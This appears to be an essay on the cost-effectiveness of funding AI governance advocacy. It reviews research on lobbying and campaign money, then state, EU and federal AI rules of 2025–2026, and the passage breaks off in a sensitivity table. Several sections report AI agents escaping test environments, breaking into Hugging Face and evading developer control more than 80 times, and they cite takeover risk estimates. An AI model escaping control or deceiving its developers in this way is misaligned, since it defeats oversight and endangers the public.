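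Lobbying can be worth the money even when it barely changes a policy's chances of being enacted. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, Kang (2015) gathered data on all federal energy legislation in the 2007–2008 Congress and the energy sector's lobbying on it. She estimated a model in which companies and groups choose how much to spend to affect a policy's chances. The effect was statistically significant but very small (0.05%, according to an editor's summary on the LSE blog). The average return on lobbying was still over 130%, because the policies were worth so much to the firms.

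If the 0.05 means percentage points, lobbying for a policy worth $1 billion to an industry produces an expected gain of $500,000, so any campaign that costs less than that is profitable. An AI governance donor can do the same calculation, shown here with invented figures. If a law would remove one basis point of existential risk, raising its chances of passing by 0.05 percentage points removes an expected 0.0005 of a basis point. If that costs $200,000, the donor pays $400 million per basis point, which is twenty times the price in the opening example but below the $1 billion that some donors might accept. An energy company can estimate what a policy is worth to it from its own accounts, while the donor has to guess how much the law would reduce the risk.

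Kang's estimate also leaves out some of what lobbyists do. In her summary of the study, Kang (2015) suggests that their presence in Washington may keep some policies off the agenda, and she leaves their influence on the content of bills to future research. Content matters a great deal in AI governance, where changing one definition could exempt most developers from a law.

Investors seem to think lobbying is profitable. *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby the Most?* examines how share prices reacted when Congress tightened the rules on lobbyists. Shares in the affected firms lost 0.7% relative to expectations over three days and 1.4% over 21 days. Unrelated news is more likely to have affected the 21-day figure, but both figures are hard to explain if lobbying is useless. They measure private profit, though, and some of that profit may come from preventing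 policy change.

Some evidence suggests that preventing policy change is easier than achieving it. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* describes a statistical analysis of the American climate bill of 2009, in which lobbying was significantly more effective when it came from firms that expected to lose money under the bill. AI governance groups usually want new rules, and the developers who would bear the cost can defend the existing ones. If preventing change is easier, the average return on all lobbying would overstate the return on money spent seeking reform. The advantage may switch to reformers once a law has passed and its opponents want to repeal it.

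### Donations

In 1972, the economist Gordon Tullock asked why companies give so little to candidates if donations buy policy. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) cites an estimate that $192,000 from sugar producers in 1985 saved a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years. If returns like that were common, other companies would donate to get them too, but 40% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, had no political action committee (PAC), the fund through which a company or union gives to candidates. PAC gifts are hard money, meaning donations made directly to a campaign and capped by law. The cap didn't explain the low totals, since the average PAC gift in the 2000 election was $1,700 and the limit was $10,000.

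Ansolabehere and colleagues surveyed nearly 40 articles on whether contributions affect how members of Congress vote. Three-quarters of the estimates showed no significant effect or an effect in the wrong direction. They also analyzed House members between 1978 and 1994, whose votes the US Chamber of Commerce rated from 0 to 100. In their simplest comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a rise of at most two points, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican was associated with a rise of more than 30. The effect of money disappeared when they compared each member only with that same member in other years. The average individual donor gave about $115, too little to buy much influence, and they concluded that most people give to politics for the reasons they give to charity or public radio.

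The quarter of estimates that showed an effect were not spread evenly across studies. In two papers on farm policy by the economist Thomas Stratmann, 21 of 30 estimates were significant. In two other papers that covered a wide variety of votes, only 11 of 150 were. Contributions may have more influence on narrow subjects that few voters follow, though another study of farm votes found a significant effect in just four of 14 estimates. Studies of roll-call votes also miss less public forms of influence. A member who always votes with the party could still help a donor by changing a paragraph in committee.

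### Why the effect is hard to measure

Comparing legislators who received money with those who didn't can make money look more or less effective than it was. If a group gives only to 50 legislators who already agree with it, and they all vote its way, money and votes will be closely related even though the money changed nothing. If the group instead gives only to 50 wavering legislators and the money wins over half of them, it gains 25 votes. But money will appear to lose votes, because only half of the recipients vote the group's way, while its existing supporters, who received nothing, all do.

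If opposing sides each spend more when the other does, the biggest budgets appear in the closest fights, and neither side's money seems to achieve anything. The money may still matter, because a side that stopped spending might lose. So a donor can't work out the value of a grant from the fact that well-funded campaigns lose half the time.

The effect of threats to spend money is even harder to observe. A legislator may change course because a rich group could spend against them, even if the group never does. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman compare researchers who look only at actual contributions to police who study guns only in robberies where someone fires one.

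Small studies can also miss rare but valuable successes. Suppose each campaign costs $1 million, and extra money turns defeat into victory in 2% of them, with each of those victories worth $200 million. The average campaign then returns four times its cost. But the richer side's success rate rises only from 50% to 52%, and a researcher would need about 5,000 contested issues to have a good chance of detecting the change, whereas Leech and colleagues had 65. Null results of this kind can rule out that money routinely buys laws, but not that it occasionally does so at a price a donor would gladly pay. They also don't help donors recognise those occasions beforehand.

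### What experiments have found

Experiments avoid the selection problem by assigning the money or the message at random. Kalla and Broockman ran one with CREDO Action, a liberal campaigning organisation seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action emailed 191 congressional offices of one party, asking each to meet about a dozen of its local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The emails described the visitors as "local campaign donors" to a randomly chosen third of the offices and as "local constituents" to the rest.

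Just over half the offices in each group granted some kind of meeting, but the donors met more senior people. They saw the member of Congress or the chief of staff in eight of 64 offices (12.5%), compared with three of 127 (2.4%) for the constituents. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain because these counts are small. The email didn't claim that the visitors had given to that particular legislator, so a generous donor with a long relationship with the legislator might get access more easily.

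The access didn't visibly change anything. Only nine of the legislators signed on to the bill during the study, in the same proportion in both groups, and Congress never voted on it. Kalla and Broockman say this reveals little about how donations affect legislation, because the numbers were so small. Donations may not bring access everywhere, either. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez tested how municipalities in five American states complied with freedom of information requests, and found no evidence that donors did better. The two results don't really conflict, because answering a records request is a legal duty, while a chief of staff can choose whom to meet.

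More experiments have tested election spending, which is aimed at voters. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments with nine of their own, run with a national door-to-door canvassing organisation. Their best estimate is that letters, phone calls and canvassing have zero effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election. Their estimate for television and online advertising is also zero, but it rests on less evidence. Contact many months before the election did shift opinions, but the effect faded before anyone voted.

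Opposing campaigns can't have cancelled the effect out, because they didn't know which voters the experimenters had contacted. Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that by the end of a general election, voters have heard most of what they care to know and rely on the party label for the rest. Persuasion had meaningful effects in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party, and in votes on ballot measures, which usually carry no party label.

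A donor considering one of the AI super PACs of 2026 should therefore ask how much it spends in primaries. (A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.) In a general election, the money might do more by raising turnout, which the estimate of zero doesn't cover. It might also pay for better targeting. In a brief on the same research, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that the canvassers ran early experiments to identify persuadable voters. In one state, this gained them 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition. The method needs a large, skilled organisation, and it didn't find persuadable voters in every election.

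The most encouraging experiment for funders of policy research comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors at a national convention to a 45-minute session about research on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited attended, and they received a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked officials in each municipality whether it was sending the letters. In the uninvited group, 32% of municipalities were, and attending the session raised the probability by ten percentage points.

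Averaged over everyone invited, the gain is about four percentage points, or about 33 municipalities that changed a policy because of one short talk. In a companion experiment with 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, participants were willing to give up the equivalent of about $36 to learn the results of a study of early childhood programmes. On average, they changed their beliefs when they saw the results, though about a quarter didn't change them at all.

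The tax letters were a nearly ideal case for research to influence policy. The policy was cheap and simple, a third of municipalities already used it, and it raised revenue for the mayor deciding on it. The invitation to the talk came from the mayors' association, which they had reason to trust. Most importantly, a Brazilian mayor can introduce such a policy without persuading a legislature. Hjort and colleagues leave open whether research would have the same effect on expensive or difficult policies, and most AI safety rules are both. They also can't rule out that the talk worked by reminding mayors about tax collection, and that the evidence was unnecessary.

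### When extra money is likely to matter

These results suggest several conditions under which more money is more likely to change a decision. No study has tested the conditions against one another, so a donor should treat them as questions to ask about a proposal.

Money probably has more influence on policy when the public isn't paying attention, because fewer opponents turn up and voters haven't told their representatives what they want. Stratmann's work on farm votes gives this some support. As of late 2026, the general question of how strictly to regulate AI is no longer obscure, since two rival networks have spent more than $110 million on it in a single election season. The details may still be obscure, such as what a developer must report after an accident or who qualifies as an independent tester. Very few voters will ever hold an opinion about these details, but they can determine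 whether a law has any effect.

Leech and colleagues point out that a bill tends to languish when few people in government are interested in it. AI's prominence should make it easier for advocates to get a hearing, but harder to control what happens afterwards. A prominent issue can also become partisan. Members of both parties have asked House leaders to act on AI, which suggests that it hasn't yet split along party lines. If it does, voters and legislators will have a party position to follow, and advocates will find them harder to persuade.

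It also helps if someone with power over the outcome is undecided. The mayors had that power, but hardly anyone in Washington can put a policy in place alone. In the comparison of sides, the only resource with a significant link to success was the number of allies in the middle ranks of government, above ordinary members of Congress but below party leaders and the White House. That result could be chance, since so many resources were tested, but it fits the idea that a campaign needs someone inside government with some authority and the time to use it.

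A comprehensive federal AI law mostly doesn't meet this condition, because too many people can block it. A governor deciding whether to sign a bill, an agency head writing rules, or an executive revising a company's safety policy is much more like a mayor. An applicant should be able to name the person who will decide and explain what that person still needs to know, so it isn't enough to say that Congress needs educating.

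The case for having a draft ready is mostly common sense, since none of these experiments compared a finished text with a vague proposal. The mayors did leave with a policy they could copy, however. AI governance has often lacked such drafts, judging by the eleven unfinished proposals that the Center for AI Policy's former director listed. Some may have been drafted since, but where a draft is still missing, a donor can pay a lawyer and an engineer to write it and estimate the cost of complying with it, then check whether they have done so.

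Money can do much less about a closed policy window. During the phone tax campaign, there was a budget surplus one year and none the next, and lobbying could not have brought it back. For AI, a window may be open because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which gave officials a concrete reason to act. Whether it is open for a particular proposal depends on the legislature's calendar and on how closely the proposal relates to the break-in. A bill on the security of internal testing is clearly related, while a treaty on computing hardware needs a longer argument and may need a different window.

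Weak opposition is the condition that AI governance most clearly lacks. Opponents of stricter rules are well funded, and they are often defending the status quo, which is easier than changing it. But they are divided. A co-founder of one leading AI company backs the campaign for stricter rules, and the phone companies' search for consumer groups as allies shows how useful unlikely partners can be to each other. A grant that brings an insurer, a trade union or a developer into a coalition may do more than the same sum spent on another advocate, provided the new partner doesn't ask for a weaker bill in return.

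## What AI governance work has changed so far

Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI models, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Supporters of governance funding can point to these laws as results, so donors no longer have to rely entirely on research from other policy areas, such as phone taxes and farm votes.

A new law alone doesn't show that a grant did any good. A donor also has to ask whether policy changed in practice, whether the funded work helped change it, whether people comply, and whether compliance lowers the risk. Suppose a grant raised a law's chance of passing by 20 percentage points, companies follow half of what the law requires, and full compliance would lower existential risk by two basis points. The grant's expected effect would then be a reduction of 0.2 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.2 basis points.

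### Working out what caused a law

Evaluators can't observe what a legislature would have done without the advocates, so they use methods designed for single cases. Contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed around 2000, starts from the grantee's theory of change. The evaluator writes down each step that should have led from the work to the law, checks whether it happened, and lists everything else that could have produced the same law, such as a scandal or a legislator who would have acted anyway. The evaluator then looks for more evidence wherever the explanation is weakest. The method produces a reasoned judgement about whether the work contributed, but no percentage, so a donor who needs one still has to choose it.

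In process tracing, an evaluator reconstructs the order of events and looks for evidence that one explanation predicts and its rivals don't. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 30% chance that a grantee's work put an audit requirement into a bill. The grantee shows that it met the sponsor's staff before the requirement appeared. If the claim is true, the meeting had to happen, but lobbyists meet staff all the time, so there might be a 70% chance of such a meeting even if the claim is false. The donor's estimate should therefore rise only from 30% to 38%. Political scientists call this a hoop test, meaning a test that a claim must pass to survive but that adds little support when passed.

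Suppose the grantee has a "smoking gun": a memo, dated before the first draft, with the same unusual wording as the bill. If there is a 60% chance of finding such a memo when the claim is true and a 5% chance when it is false, finding it should raise the donor's probability that the claim is true from 30% to 84%. Grantees choose what to show, so a donor should also talk to the legislator's staff and to people who lobbied against the bill. Several groups may each have been necessary to pass a law, so their claims of credit can add up to more than one law even if nobody is lying.

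### California's two attempts

SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. Its official sponsors included Encode, an advocacy group founded by students, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had funded. The bill set off major lobbying by the tech industry, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, so an evaluation that autumn would have counted the effort as a failure.

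A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator, with Encode again among the sponsors. The law, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish frameworks explaining how they assess and reduce risks, and to follow them. After the veto, Newsom had asked a panel of experts for advice, and Wiener built SB 53 around several of their recommendations. SB 53 would therefore probably not have existed in 2025 without the failed campaign for SB 1047, so the evaluator's verdict would have been premature.

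It is much less clear that the sponsors were necessary. Wiener has written several AI laws and might have acted without the sponsors. Industry consent is another strong explanation for why the bill became law. The San Francisco Public Press reports that Wiener softened the bill after lobbyists complained that early drafts contained too many constraints, and Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. OpenAI opposed it, though The American Prospect lists OpenAI among the companies whose input weakened it. Newsom signed this bill, which most of the industry could accept, after vetoing an earlier one that much of the industry had fought hard.

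The evidence on compliance so far is mixed. In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires, promising to rate each new model from one to three on cyber offence, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, on harmful manipulation and on loss of control. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI then published no such ratings for three releases, including GPT-6 Astra, its newest model. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, also found no ratings in the documents that accompanied them. OpenAI assessed the models under its own older policy, but the Midas Project says that policy has no loss-of-control category. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. The missing ratings are easy to verify, but only a court can settle whether leaving them out broke the law.

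Even perfect compliance might not mean much, because each company writes the rules it must follow. A company that writes a strict framework is more exposed to fines than one that writes a vague framework, which is hard to violate. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* put Anthropic's annual revenue rate at $14 billion in February 2026, or about $1 million every 40 minutes. Bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

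SB 53 didn't cover the kind of incident many people would expect an AI safety law to cover. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the law's disclosure and enforcement rules didn't apply when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed its role, though SB 53 didn't require it to.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes. Both are far older than SB 53, so the state could have brought those claims without it. SB 53 may still help indirectly. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and breaking its own policies, which is easier to prove when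 a company has had to publish its policies.

The complaint also shows that officials had learned little through routine reporting. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but only after an investigation had begun. The state says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major lab has found.

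### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the entire bill with the text of SB 53, almost verbatim, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported. She and the legislature then agreed on changes. She signed the act on 19 December and an amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

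The table compares the three versions. Details on the first two come from Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, those on the deal from City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), and those on the final text from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| | Legislature's bill | Governor's proposal | Final law |
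|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers that spent over $100m on training compute | Developers with over $500m in annual revenue | Developers with over $500m in annual revenue |
| Models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Release banned | No ban | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10m, then $30m for repeats | $1m | $1m, then $3m for repeats |

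The release ban was the provision most likely to reduce risk directly, because it would have stopped a company from selling a model that failed the company's own safety tests. The change from compute to revenue exempts a developer that builds a powerful model before earning much from it. Hochul's proposal also dropped a rule for companies that use large models to train smaller ones. The sponsors had aimed that rule partly at China's DeepSeek.

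The sponsors won some provisions that California lacks. Companies must report an incident once they reasonably believe it has occurred. A new state office will receive the reports and can write further rules. The final law is clearly better than Hochul's original proposal, which would have added little because the largest developers already had to obey the same rules in California. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between that proposal and a veto.

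The RAISE Act's passage owes a lot to the determination of Alex Bores, the assembly member who wrote it. Bores has a master's degree in machine learning and spent several years at the software company Palantir. He told Transformer (*An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*) that he acted because companies hadn't lived up to safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. He circulated drafts to the leading developers months before introducing the bill. It also had the support of labour groups, investors and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and 84% of New Yorkers backed it in a poll. A funder who wants credit for the law would have to show what its grantees added to Bores's work and this support.

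Industry pressure is the obvious explanation for the cuts. One lobbying group, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital ads against this and other New York bills. Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, ran an ad attacking Bores days before Hochul's deadline. One person who had seen Hochul's changes guessed that the super PAC had scared her. Her spokesperson said donations had no effect on her decisions, and Bores himself had recently held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for her campaign.

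But Hochul's text doesn't quite fit the explanation that she was simply giving the industry what it wanted. According to Lapowsky's sources, New York's own tech lobbying group preferred some of the RAISE wording to SB 53's, and she ignored that preference. She may have wanted a single standard across states at a time when President Trump was threatening to override their laws. The copied text does show that SB 53 shaped New York's law. SB 53's backers can claim some credit for that, but they also gave Hochul a weaker model to copy, and without it New York might have kept its release ban.

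RAISE would probably not have required a report of the Hugging Face break-in either. According to Mondaq, reportable incidents include a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophe with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of such a catastrophe. Only the clause on deception might have applied. The sponsors fought hard to keep the 72-hour deadline, but it applies only to incidents that the law makes reportable. The new office may be able to use its rulemaking power to add incidents like this one, and a donor could pay someone to draft the rule.

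### Illinois, Britain and the European Union

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires outside audits from 2028. The audits address a weakness of California's SB 53, under which a company reports on itself, but nobody can know before 2028 whether the auditors will be competent or independent. Illinois legislators normally finish their session by the end of May, so they probably passed the bill before the July break-in, in which case the break-in can't explain their votes. The bill may still have passed because of public concern, the example of California and New York, or the sponsor's own determination, rather than any funded campaign.

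Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023 rather than passing a new law. By then, the release of ChatGPT had made AI a prominent issue, and Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had decided to host an international summit on AI safety. Philanthropy contributed mainly by supporting the field from which the institute could hire. Jade Leung, who became its chief technology officer, had earlier worked at GovAI. Sunak might well have founded the institute without that funding, but he would have had fewer specialists to hire.

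The institute tests models before and after release. Companies give it access voluntarily, and it can't block a release, so its effect on risk depends on what developers do with its findings. A count of its evaluations is much less useful for judging that effect than a record of each serious flaw it found before a release, whether the developer fixed it, and whether the developer's own testers had already found it.

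The European Union has the strongest powers on this list. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. A company with $14 billion in revenue could be fined up to $420 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Most leading developers signed a code of practice on how to comply, though Meta refused. The powers are only a few months old, and signing the code doesn't show what a company will do when a deadline conflicts with a safety test.

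Funded advocates have a better claim to have changed policy in the EU than in Britain, because of the order of events. The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, urged legislators to add some, and drafts by member governments covered such systems by mid-2022. ChatGPT appeared that November, so it can't explain why they were included, though it probably helps explain why the final rules were stronger. The nonprofit's claim therefore passes the hoop test, meaning that the timing doesn't rule it out. But other people were asking for the same change, and a donor would need the drafting history to know whose argument persuaded anyone.

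### Failed bills and broken promises

The US Congress has passed no comprehensive law on frontier AI. A House Republican and a House Democrat proposed the FRONTIER Act in June 2026. It would require incident reports and independent audits, and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counts 11 co-sponsors for the act and describes other pending bills that would require shutdown controls or ban superintelligence. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), by late September, a week before the Senate left for the elections, the only measure Congress could plausibly have passed was a weak one on electricity costs.

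Attempts to override state AI laws have mostly failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was central to that defeat. After receiving $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026, Public First Action made her one of the first candidates it supported. That support came too late to have influenced her in 2025, but other legislators may learn from it that opposing the industry can bring campaign support.

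In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. An order can't repeal a state law, but it can pressure a state into changing it. Colorado had passed a broad AI act in 2024, and both the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the governor signed a weaker replacement in May 2026, before any court had ruled. An evaluator who had recorded the act as a success in 2024 could no longer count most of it.

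The November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) now considers it far less likely that Congress will override state laws. The FRONTIER Act originally included a three-year override, but on 19 November its Democratic sponsor called for "floor preemption", under which states could keep any law that protects people more than the federal one. State laws are still under threat. The president can veto bills, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026) notes that the election left Trump's order and the task force in place.

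Voluntary company commitments are easier to secure than laws, but companies can also drop them more easily. In 2023 the team that became METR proposed that developers commit in advance to stop if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards, and Anthropic published a policy of this kind that September. By the usual tests this was an excellent result for a small organisation, since the idea had a clear source and a leading company adopted it. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. The pledge should have withstood that competitive pressure. It lasted about two and a half years, so a donor should count only what it achieved in that time and whatever survives in the replacement policy.

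The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has the same weakness. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX promised Trump "robust internal controls", but CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the commitments are voluntary. Bores wrote the RAISE Act because he thought companies had neglected earlier promises to the White House. So far, the new accord is evidence that executives and the president wanted to be seen to act. It could still matter if it gives safety staff an argument to use inside their companies or gives Congress a text to turn into law.

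### What the 2026 incidents changed

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's, and politicians and companies responded quickly. On 21 August OpenAI, which had opposed California's law, asked the state to strengthen it by covering models still in training or evaluation. A bipartisan group of attorneys general urged Congress to regulate large developers in light of the incidents and warnings from insiders, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). By early October, Newsom had ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents and signed two bills on AI safeguards.

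Here the evidence that the incidents were the cause is nearly conclusive, because the officials gave them as their reason and OpenAI's request would have covered almost exactly what its own agents had done. The mood had changed enough for Bonta to sue one of California's most valuable companies. Half of the $366 billion in AI venture capital the state attracted in 2026 went to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and the boom had helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus.

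Public anger had other sources as well. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres. People who object to a data centre's electricity use may have no opinion about losing control of AI. Their votes make it easier to pass AI legislation, but not necessarily legislation that prevents a catastrophe.

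Philanthropy contributed to the response but didn't cause the alarm. METR and Redwood Research could investigate the break-in because donors had already paid for their staff. The FRONTIER Act was ready a month before the break-in, so legislators who suddenly wanted to act had a text to support. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate in September but expected progress to be slow. By early December the incidents had led to investigations, a lawsuit and many proposals in Washington, but no federal law on frontier models.

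### Two readings of the record

Optimists can argue that AI governance is tractable, and that modest laws give states the offices and experience they need to pass better ones. A vetoed bill returned as a law within a year, and New York then passed a somewhat stronger one despite an order from the president and a super PAC with over $100 million. Illinois followed with audit requirements. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, now asks for more laws like it.

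A sceptic would reply that legislators have passed mostly transparency rules and dropped the provisions that would have constrained anyone. The leading state law did not cover the largest known loss-of-control incident, which changed political attitudes more than years of grants had. If Barnett and Scher are right that light-touch regulation is "extremely unsafe", many more laws like SB 53 could pass without removing much of the danger. They still want research on what visibility governments should have into private AI development, partly because lighter measures might help a country move to stronger ones.

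Newsom and Hochul signed their state laws months before the break-in, so the sceptic is wrong that the incidents of 2026 caused them. Advocates and determined legislators got the laws passed when few voters were paying attention, although nobody has shown how much the advocates' funding mattered. The sceptic has the better case so far on whether the laws have reduced risk. A donor can reasonably use the state laws to estimate the chance of passing another transparency law, but they are weak evidence about the chance of winning a licensing system or an international halt.

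Comparing companies could give better evidence about the risk. SB 53 places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. If the law works, developers just above that line should have improved their testing and security more since 2025 than developers of similar models just below it. There are few such companies, so the comparison would be rough, and an evaluator would have to allow for the larger firms' bigger budgets. Documents from California's lawsuit might show whether anyone at OpenAI delayed a test or a release because of SB 53. From January 2027, companies will send New York's office quarterly summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models, and a year later the office must start publishing anonymised findings about incidents.

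A donor could compare bills from before and after July 2026 to learn what funded work contributes. Advocates' preparation probably mattered if the provisions legislators adopted after the break-in were ones advocates had already written, but probably not if legislators wrote new ones themselves. Utah may provide a small natural experiment. In early 2026, state representative Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill there that would have required safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protections. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he told a panel he will bring it back next session. If it passes with the same text and no more funded support than before, the most likely explanation is the change in public mood. If it fails again while similar bills pass in states where advocates have hired staff, advocates will have a stronger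 claim that their work made a difference.

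## Building a cost-effectiveness estimate

A cost-effectiveness estimate needs a figure for every step between a grant and a safer world. The state laws of 2025 and 2026 provide a basis for rough odds on some steps, but the odds for the rest are guesses.

As a hypothetical example, a policy group wants $1 million to draft and promote a state law that would send outside inspectors into the test environments where developers run their most capable models. OpenAI's agents escaped from a similar environment in July 2026, so legislators should be willing to consider the idea.

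### From a grant to a price

The donor begins by stating the outcome, here a lower chance of an existential catastrophe this century. "Better AI policy" is too vague, because almost any new law would count as a success. The donor should also state what other dangers they are assuming. A commenter on *.01% Fund* (2022), a proposal for a new existential risk fund, gives an extreme example. If a project removes a 1% risk and there are no other dangers, humanity's chance of survival rises from 99% to 100%, a gain of 100 basis points. If other, independent dangers carry a 99% risk, the same project raises it from 0.99% to 1%, a gain of one basis point. With other risks of 10%, the gain shrinks by only a tenth, so most estimates can leave out this adjustment.

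The donor next writes the theory of change as a chain of conditional probabilities, each the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones have. For example, a bill with an influential sponsor is much more likely to pass than the average bill, and the probability of passage should reflect that. The donor estimates these probabilities twice, once with the grant and once without it.

| Step | With the grant | Without it |
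|---|---|---|
| Someone has a workable draft ready for the session | 80% | 40% |
| An influential legislator sponsors it | 50% | 50% |
| It becomes law with the inspections intact | 20% | 15% |
| Overall chance of the law | 8% | 3% |

The grant adds five percentage points. An applicant who fills in only the left-hand column will report eight, overstating the result by more than half, and the error is larger if several groups are already working on the same bill.

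The donor can estimate the law's effect on the outcome by reusing the previous section's invented figures that compliance delivers half of the possible benefit and that full compliance would remove two basis points. The grant then removes an expected 0.05 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.05 of a basis point, at a cost of $20 million per basis point. If another funder would have paid, the donor also has to adjust for replaceability.

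Multiplying a long series of probabilities can mislead, because each added step multiplies the estimate by a number below one. Someone who wants a plan to look hopeless can keep splitting its steps, especially if they ignore that success at one step often makes the next more likely. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, written by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour for the campaign group ControlAI, puts the group's chance of securing an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI) at about 10% with $50 million a year and 30% with $500 million. They say these figures come mostly from gut feeling. One of them had started assigning a probability to each barrier, but stopped short of a formal calculation because adding barriers kept lowering the result.

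Multiplying the probabilities of the necessary conditions is still a useful check on the gut estimate. ControlAI lists six conditions, including that the issue becomes one of the ten most prominent in the United States and that the countries behind a ban can deter any that refuse to join. If the six are equally likely, each needs about a 68% chance, given the ones before it, to produce a 10% chance overall. At 50% each the product is 1.6%, and at 30% it is 0.07%. A donor who thinks 68% is far too high for one of the conditions can identify specifically where they disagree with ControlAI.

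Few published figures exist for the last link. *Best practices already exist*, an essay on AI governance, quotes a tentative estimate from Greenblatt, a researcher who tried to work out how much political will is worth. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% in roughly today's conditions, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to implement safety measures. Under a strong, enforced international agreement with a slowdown, he puts it at about 7%, a fall of about 3,800 basis points.

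Multiplying this by ControlAI's estimated 10% chance of success gives an expected reduction of 380 basis points. If the campaign took three years and cost $150 million, each basis point would cost about $400,000, one-fiftieth of the figure for the invented grant. If the chance of success were 1.6%, and the same proportional cut applied to a 5% risk instead of a 45% one, each basis point would cost a little over $22 million. The $400,000 figure is therefore low mostly because of two guesses by people who already think that the danger is very great and that a ban or slowdown is the answer.

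### Ranges, and the input that matters most

So far each link has a single figure, which hides how little the donor knows. The donor can instead give each input a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The table shows how the price of the inspection grant changes when one input moves to the end of its range and the others stay in the middle.

| Input | Range | Price at the low end | Price at the high end |
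|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the law's chance of passing | 1 to 25 points | $100m | $4m |
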